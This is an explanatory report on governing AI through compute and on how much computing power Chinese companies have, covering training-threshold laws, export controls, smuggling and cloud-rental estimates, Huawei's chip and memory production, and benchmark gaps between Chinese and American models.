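# Chinese access to computing power and the governance of AI through compute

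## What does it mean to govern AI through compute?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and by extension the chips that provide it. A government can track who has how many chips and what they use them for, allocate compute to some users rather than others, or restrict it. Governments already do some of each. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Researchers have also proposed treaties that would require states to declare their chips to one another.

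China complicates all of these schemes. Its companies train their own large models on both imported and Chinese-made chips, and its government has not agreed to any of the rules just listed.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for these weights. The developer feeds data through the network, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do many of these operations at once, and training a large model takes thousands of them, connected by a fast network in one data center.

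Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular service runs many copies, so most AI compute goes to inference. The paper cites older estimates of 80 to 90 percent from Nvidia and 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business.

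Regulators can detect the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) more easily than its use. Training ties up thousands of chips, which is hard to hide. Once training ends, the model is a file that people can copy or steal and then run on a cluster too small for anyone to notice. This is why Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI will not be enough for the worst risks, and that some rules have to apply during development.

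Three units recur in this subject. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so a chip does not score higher just for running faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak performance, so a chip with a TPP of 8,000 counts as half. TPP and H100e both leave out memory, networking and software, so two stocks with the same H100e count can differ a good deal in what they can train.

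### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI clusters can be detected because of their size. A standard Nvidia system with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. That requires a large building with a conspicuous power connection. But a satellite image does not reveal what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centers hold ordinary servers. Software can help identify AI training if the operator cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested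 these classifiers against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. If one company is using a chip's full capacity, another cannot use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Algorithms and data are not excludable once they are public. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Exclusion is even easier when the user only rents the chip. Lennart Heim, one of the 2024 paper's lead authors, said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that a cloud company can end remote access (the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network) at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control.

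Compute is also easy to count, unlike the talent of a research team, because chips have published specifications that a regulator can add up.

The supply chain bears most directly on China, and it is also the property most likely to change. Making an AI chip takes roughly four things:

- **Design.** Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote.
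- **Fabrication.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.
- **Memory.** Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged beside the processor. Most of it comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. HBM is the main bottleneck in Chinese chip production.
- **Tools.** TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

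The countries that together control these steps, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, can be called the supplier coalition. If they agree on who may have advanced chips, anyone they exclude has to smuggle the chips, rent them or learn to make them.

### What governments can do with it

Sastry and colleagues sort the ways to govern AI through compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what, and a government could improve it by requiring cloud companies to check the identity of large customers and report very large training jobs. Allocation means changing who gets to build. The US National AI Research Resource does this on a small scale by giving academics access to compute they could not otherwise afford. Enforcement means ensuring that developers follow the rules, and the proposals for it are more speculative.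 One is to physically limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that nobody can assemble a cluster big enough for a forbidden training run. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

They also concede that compute is a rough proxy. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute a general one needs. In the 2023 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, argued that if training keeps getting cheaper, models that once needed a supercomputer will eventually fit on a home computer, and monitoring large clusters will no longer help. Heim replied, in essence, that compute governance gains time. This is a modest claim, but it makes the approach worth considering if the dangerous years fall within that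 time.

### Training thresholds and their legal status

Training thresholds have gone further into law than any other form of compute governance. A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the current text of *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

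These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand access to a model, fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

American rules use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023, requiring developers to tell the federal government about training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later put the same figure into a statute, SB 53, which is in force. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total and reserves the heaviest duties for developers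 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

New York and Illinois have copied the threshold. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Illinois delays its main duties, including a yearly independent audit, until 2028. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it. Of these thresholds, only the EU's and California's bind developers as of December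 2026.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, some 40 percent of its peak. Over 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, each chip contributes about 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, the 29,000 chips draw about 37 megawatts. Half as many chips could finish the run in 200 days. A run at the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as large, needs only about 2,900 chips for 100 days and less than 4 megawatts, an ordinary load for a commercial data center.

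A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes some 20 months. When they wrote, in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. To keep the thresholds current, the Commission can amend its figure, and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

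A harder problem is that regulators rely on developers to report their own compute use. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking how much compute a training run used. This may be tolerable when a company has offices, auditors and whistleblowers within the regulator's reach, but it would not be when the figures come from a foreign government.

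### Three kinds of regime

Much confusion about China and compute comes from treating different arrangements as one policy. At least three need to be distinguished, because each depends on China in a different way.

The most familiar kind of governance is one country's rules for its own developers, such as California's law and the EU's AI Act. The EU's act also covers any foreign company that places a model on the European market, so a Chinese developer that sells there has the same duties as a French one. Models above the threshold are not exempt even if they are released as open source. Rules like these require nothing of the Chinese government, but they rest on the assumption that whatever Chinese developers build outside the rules will not cancel the safety gained or harm the regulating country more than it is willing to accept.

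The countries that supply chips can also set limits without China's consent. The existing example is the US export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, in place since October 2022. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were trying to tighten them last month. The US wrote the controls to slow China's technology, especially its military technology, and they do not offer China chips in return for safer practices. Heim sketched a version that would, in which suppliers sell only to countries that enforce agreed rules on how developers use the chips. Both approaches fail if China has good alternatives, so they depend on Chinese factories being unable to fill the gap soon and on smuggling and remote access staying small. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip ends up after the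 sale and who is renting it, but provide no means of doing so.

An international agreement that binds China depends on the most assumptions. The Chinese government would have to want it, sign it, declare its chips, and accept some way for the other parties to verify that it complies. Each party would also need confidence that the others held little undeclared compute, meaning chips they had not reported. The technology for this is not ready. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips to count their operations, are also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty signed now would have to rely on cruder methods, such as inspections, power readings and chip registries.

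### What is in dispute

Whether Chinese compute matters to the design of a regime depends partly on how much of it there is. In the worked example, reaching the American threshold takes 29,000 H100e running for a hundred days, so a country with many times that number can cross it whenever it likes. Whether regulators elsewhere can safely leave that country out depends on what it can do with the rest of its chips and how far a shortage holds its developers back.

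Regimes differ in how much buy-in they need, meaning the degree of cooperation required from a government, which ranges from merely tolerating a regime to admitting foreign inspectors. Even if China has a lot of compute, some regimes may work without its cooperation. A domestic safety rule, for example, may need none from Beijing even if Chinese developers have plenty of chips.

Many advocates of compute governance want it to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. China's leaders would also suffer in such a disaster. Whether that is reason enough for them to accept limits on their own AI industry depends on how likely they think the disaster is, what they would have to give up, and whether they believe the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

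## How much compute do Chinese companies have, and where does it come from?

At the start of 2026, Chinese companies probably had access to two to three million H100e, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. They bought some chips legally from American firms and some from Chinese ones. They also got chips from smugglers, had chips made abroad through front companies, and rented time on machines in other countries. Company accounts give a fair idea of the legal purchases. The rest is harder to count, and published totals differ mostly because they include different things.

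### The totals

The research group Epoch AI has published two different figures for China's share of AI compute. The more recent one uses customs records and data on Chinese production to track where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The other figure, from April 2026, is just over 5 percent. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China and leaves out smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It also leaves out rented chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts compute as belonging to the cloud company that owns it, whoever uses it.

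Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between the ownership share and the customs figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei add about another 1 percent. Adding both to the ownership share gives 9 or 10 percent, close to the customs figure. The sum is rough because the two datasets cover different periods. Still, Chinese customs seem to record at least some illegally exported chips. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

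*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older estimate, instead added up the performance of known large AI clusters and found about 75 percent of it in the United States and 15 percent in China. The result depends on which clusters are publicly known, and a cluster's location does not show who uses it.

The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates in spring 2026 that do include rented compute. In the first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies owned or rented. He arrived at 2.8 million H100e, made up as follows.

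| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The next day, ChinaTalk published a second, independent estimate by Nick Corvino, based on what the chips are used for. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because chips that serve such requests are idle nearly half the time, these uses require about 431,000. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, because the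 rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives about 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's count.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on the share of the fleet assumed to be at work. It falls to 1.9 million if that share is 30 percent and rises to 5.6 million if it is 10 percent. Corvino also seems to correct for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests and between training runs. By Corvino's figures, only about 270,000 H100e are computing at an average moment, and dividing that by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million.

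In a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, an official put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second, at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with Zakaria's total of 1.8 million without rented chips. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals about 0.8 million H100e.

These numbers go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI found in October 2026. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Unless Chinese purchases grow as fast, China's share of the total will shrink even as its stock increases.

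But the share does not matter for crossing a training threshold, because even 1.4 million H100e is almost 50 times what a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

### Legal imports

Nvidia has sold China several kinds of chips, most of them designed to stay just within the US export rules at the time. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Over the following year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. After the US government restricted those too, Nvidia offered the H20 and sold about 1.5 million until April 2025.

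The H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100, so 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has very fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. Chinese companies may therefore be better equipped to serve users than their H100e total suggests.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In 2026 it was unclear how many would be sold to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

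Far fewer than that arrived. In March, RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reported that Nvidia had orders and was restarting production, but had not yet recorded any revenue from China. The Chinese government then held up the imports itself, because it did not want its companies to rely more heavily on American technology. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in all. By early November, about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

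Nvidia's accounts also suggest a modest number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported. Hopper includes the H200, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from it. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales, so Nvidia had either booked most of those sales earlier or not booked them at all.

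Together, the reports suggest between a few tens of thousands and 200,000 H200s in mainland China by late 2026. The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, may matter more. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. They may not all be delivered, since the US and Chinese governments have both stopped Nvidia shipments before.

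### Chips made in China

Chinese companies now make most of the AI chips that China buys openly. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected them to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market this year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). An analyst cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55 percent in 2025. The two estimates may define the market differently, but the change is too big for that to explain it. It partly reflects how few foreign chips entered the country.

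Huawei dominates this production. Zakaria credits its Ascend chips with about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese designers had supplied by spring 2026. The next largest suppliers were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with about 70,000, and Cambricon, with 44,000.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, roughly four times as many, and each is far more powerful. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will add less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 percent.

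Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, predicted that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a range from 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, his central estimate comes to about 800,000 H100e. He expected about 60 percent of this, or 480,000 H100e, to come from licensed H200s and about a quarter, or 200,000 H100e, from Huawei. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. At most 200,000 H200s seem to have reached the mainland, while Huawei was on course to supply more than four times what he had predicted for it.

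Grunewald was nearly right about how many H200s Nvidia could supply. Deliveries would have beaten the forecast if the Chinese government had let in the chips in Hong Kong. Grunewald misjudged what the government would allow, which is hard to predict from production data. Grunewald also expected a memory shortage to hold back Huawei's Ascend production, but Huawei partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip that does not need the scarce type of memory.

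### Why memory holds Huawei back

When a language model writes an answer, the AI chip running it repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and slow memory leaves the processor idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster because thousands of tiny wires connect each stack of memory chips to the processor. The stacks are difficult to make, and Chinese firms have only recently begun to produce them in volume.

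Processors are less of a constraint than memory. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) concluded that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had enough capacity to make far more Ascend processors than Huawei could find memory for. That may be changing. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity.

Huawei has lived off a stockpile. Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch expects the last of them to go into chips this year. Its breakdown of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 shows how little Chinese-made HBM there is:

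- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory.
- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs, which use the remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC.
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The 950PR is meant for the stage when a model processes the user's request. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data to and from memory, so slow memory slows it down less. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

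Epoch then estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It relies on analysts' estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumes that Huawei gets most of the output. Huawei would then make about a million H100e in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much usable HBM but gets 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much.

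The second gap grows because Huawei is limited to an older manufacturing process. SMIC lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch expects this to last until at least 2030. Huawei can put more or larger dies into each package, but Nvidia is doing the same. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should come close to a chip Nvidia released in late 2024.

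The 1 percent figure is deliberately narrow, and people who quote it should say so. It excludes smuggled HBM and all chips built with other memory, such as the 950PR, which alone supplies roughly 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026. Epoch leaves such chips out of its baseline, noting that Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no more of them, but plans can change when memory is short. Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. By that measure, its output from Chinese HBM would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed.

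Epoch also tested assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale, worth over $40 billion, implausible. For 2030, Epoch supposed that China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect and devotes 30 percent of its wafers to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e. Even if Nvidia's output did not grow after 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

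For a regulator with a fixed threshold, the absolute amount of compute matters more than the ratio, which is more relevant to someone worried about a race. The absolute amounts are large. In the narrow case for 2028, a million H100e a year would be enough for more than thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. In the optimistic case for 2030, a single year would add most of the compute that the whole world had at the end of 2025.

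### One Chinese data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one site that uses these chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's size from satellite images, the capacity of its cooling equipment and company disclosures. By this estimate, it had about 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, when a third building began operating. Epoch expects a fourth building to bring the total to 104,000 around the end of this year, and projects 141,000 for early 2028.

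That makes Horinger about 7 percent as large as the world's biggest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 in a standard Nvidia server. Still, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days if its Ascends ran as efficiently as H100s do in training, which is doubtful. Most of the Chinese stock is presumably spread over many smaller sites, which are harder to see from above.

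### Chips made abroad and smuggled chips

Some of the chips counted as Chinese contain major foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found a processor made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC is not allowed to make such chips for Huawei, which obtained them through other companies. Zakaria counts the 910C as domestic, and it accounts for about 500,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the table's domestic row. More than half of that compute therefore came from a chip that relied at least partly on foreign factories. Epoch assumes that by the end of 2026 Huawei will have used up its stockpile of foreign parts. After that, its output will be a better measure of what China can make alone.

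Smuggling of finished chips grew after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, and at the top of the range they make up most of it.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, but many shipments surely went unnoticed. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This approach gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second approach starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips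 is not illegal and journalists can talk to dealers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each sells to get about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. Zakaria started from that figure to reach the total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch borrowed part of its dealer model from the same work. A single new case can also change an estimate, as when US prosecutors charged several people with diverting about $2.5 billion of servers and Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

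Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not show how useful they are. Nvidia does not service them, and chips that arrive in small lots are hard to combine into one large cluster. Prices suggest that smugglers are not keeping up with demand. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking over $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

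### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy, which US law long permitted in most cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. It also says that much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

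Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Zakaria's figures imply 36 percent. The chips in these overseas centers are better than most in China, because foreign data center owners can buy Nvidia's latest models.

Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong. The chips that train a model together exchange data within one building, so it hardly matters that the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Zakaria's article.

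How much US compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that do not rent them out, and chips used by the leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million H100e that Chinese customers could in principle have rented. For the lower limit, King added up the deals that journalists had reported, which came to 670,000 H100e. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, but that limit leaves out any deals that went unreported. Zakaria multiplied the known projects by a factor to account for undiscovered ones and estimated a million.

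Growth is just as hard to judge. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms' overseas compute would rise from about one million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That was before the US government announced on 16 November that data centers abroad would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Two of Nvidia's server partners have since suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and Tencent has said its next models may take longer to develop.

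Rented compute should be easier to measure than smuggled compute because every customer has a contract and pays a bill, but the cloud companies don't share these records. Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The new licence applications may give the US government its first systematic figures, though only for the customers who apply.

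## How far does a shortage of compute hold Chinese developers back?

Any one Chinese company can train with only a fraction of China's chips, because dozens of developers share them and most of the chips are used to answer users' requests. With all of the 128,000 H100e in Corvino's estimate for training, one laboratory could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. If ten laboratories shared them equally, each would need more than seven months.

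In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimated that the 2025 supply of Huawei's Ascend chips, running at their rated speed, could perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for a hundred training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. But they noted that the chips were split among many developers, much of the work was inference, and large Ascend clusters ran well below their rated speed.

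### One laboratory or a whole industry

The Chinese government could try to concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American ones, even if China remained far behind in total. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written while he was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Barath Harithas argues that this is all China needs to do, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival that has more warheads. Harithas projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The largest American training cluster at the time had about 100,000, so China would have enough chips to match it.

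The figure of 4.6 million overstates China's computing power because it counts weak chips the same as strong ones and includes deliveries that the US government later stopped. The argument still holds if China has only two to three million H100 equivalents, since a cluster of 100,000 would be 3 to 5 percent of the total. Harithas expects the strategy to fail later, because a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030.

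Lennart Heim thinks most of the damage from a compute shortage doesn't show up in single training runs. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but it makes fewer of them at a higher cost and has little room to try new ones. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with less compute can therefore protect its most important training run and cut back elsewhere, with fewer experiments, fewer users, and fewer companies at the frontier.

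These cuts also hold back later models, as Heim explained in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. A developer that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less money, so it can buy fewer chips for the next model. In the same interview, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, gave a reason to doubt that chips were the main constraint in 2024. Renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, and most big Chinese technology companies were not increasing their investment as American ones were, which looks more like weak demand than a shortage.

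By late 2026 the shortage was clear. Engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, said that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July and apologised in October for limiting how much customers could use its successor. In mid-November DeepSeek put limits on its chatbot, including on the length of documents it would read, so that it could use more chips for training.

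As Heim predicted, DeepSeek freed compute for its next model by giving its users less, which is a small example of concentrating compute. This does not refute Harithas. The two mainly disagree about which outcome matters. A single well-equipped laboratory is enough if the worry is one very dangerous model, but the national total matters much more if the worry is which economy gets the most out of AI.

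### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from how different models perform on it and gives more credit for solving harder problems. Epoch AI found that an American model always led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

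Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to show otherwise. It put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464.

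The percentage means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter and the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. A difference of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a real but modest advantage. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot are also too easy to show a difference between two good models.

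A small gap in scores can also take months to close. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about eight points, on a scale where leading models scored around 150 at the end of 2025. The same gap represents less time when the frontier advances faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were eight points behind the best closed ones, a lag of only four months.

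The choice of test matters even more. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found almost no gap in mathematics but a very large one elsewhere (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
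| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
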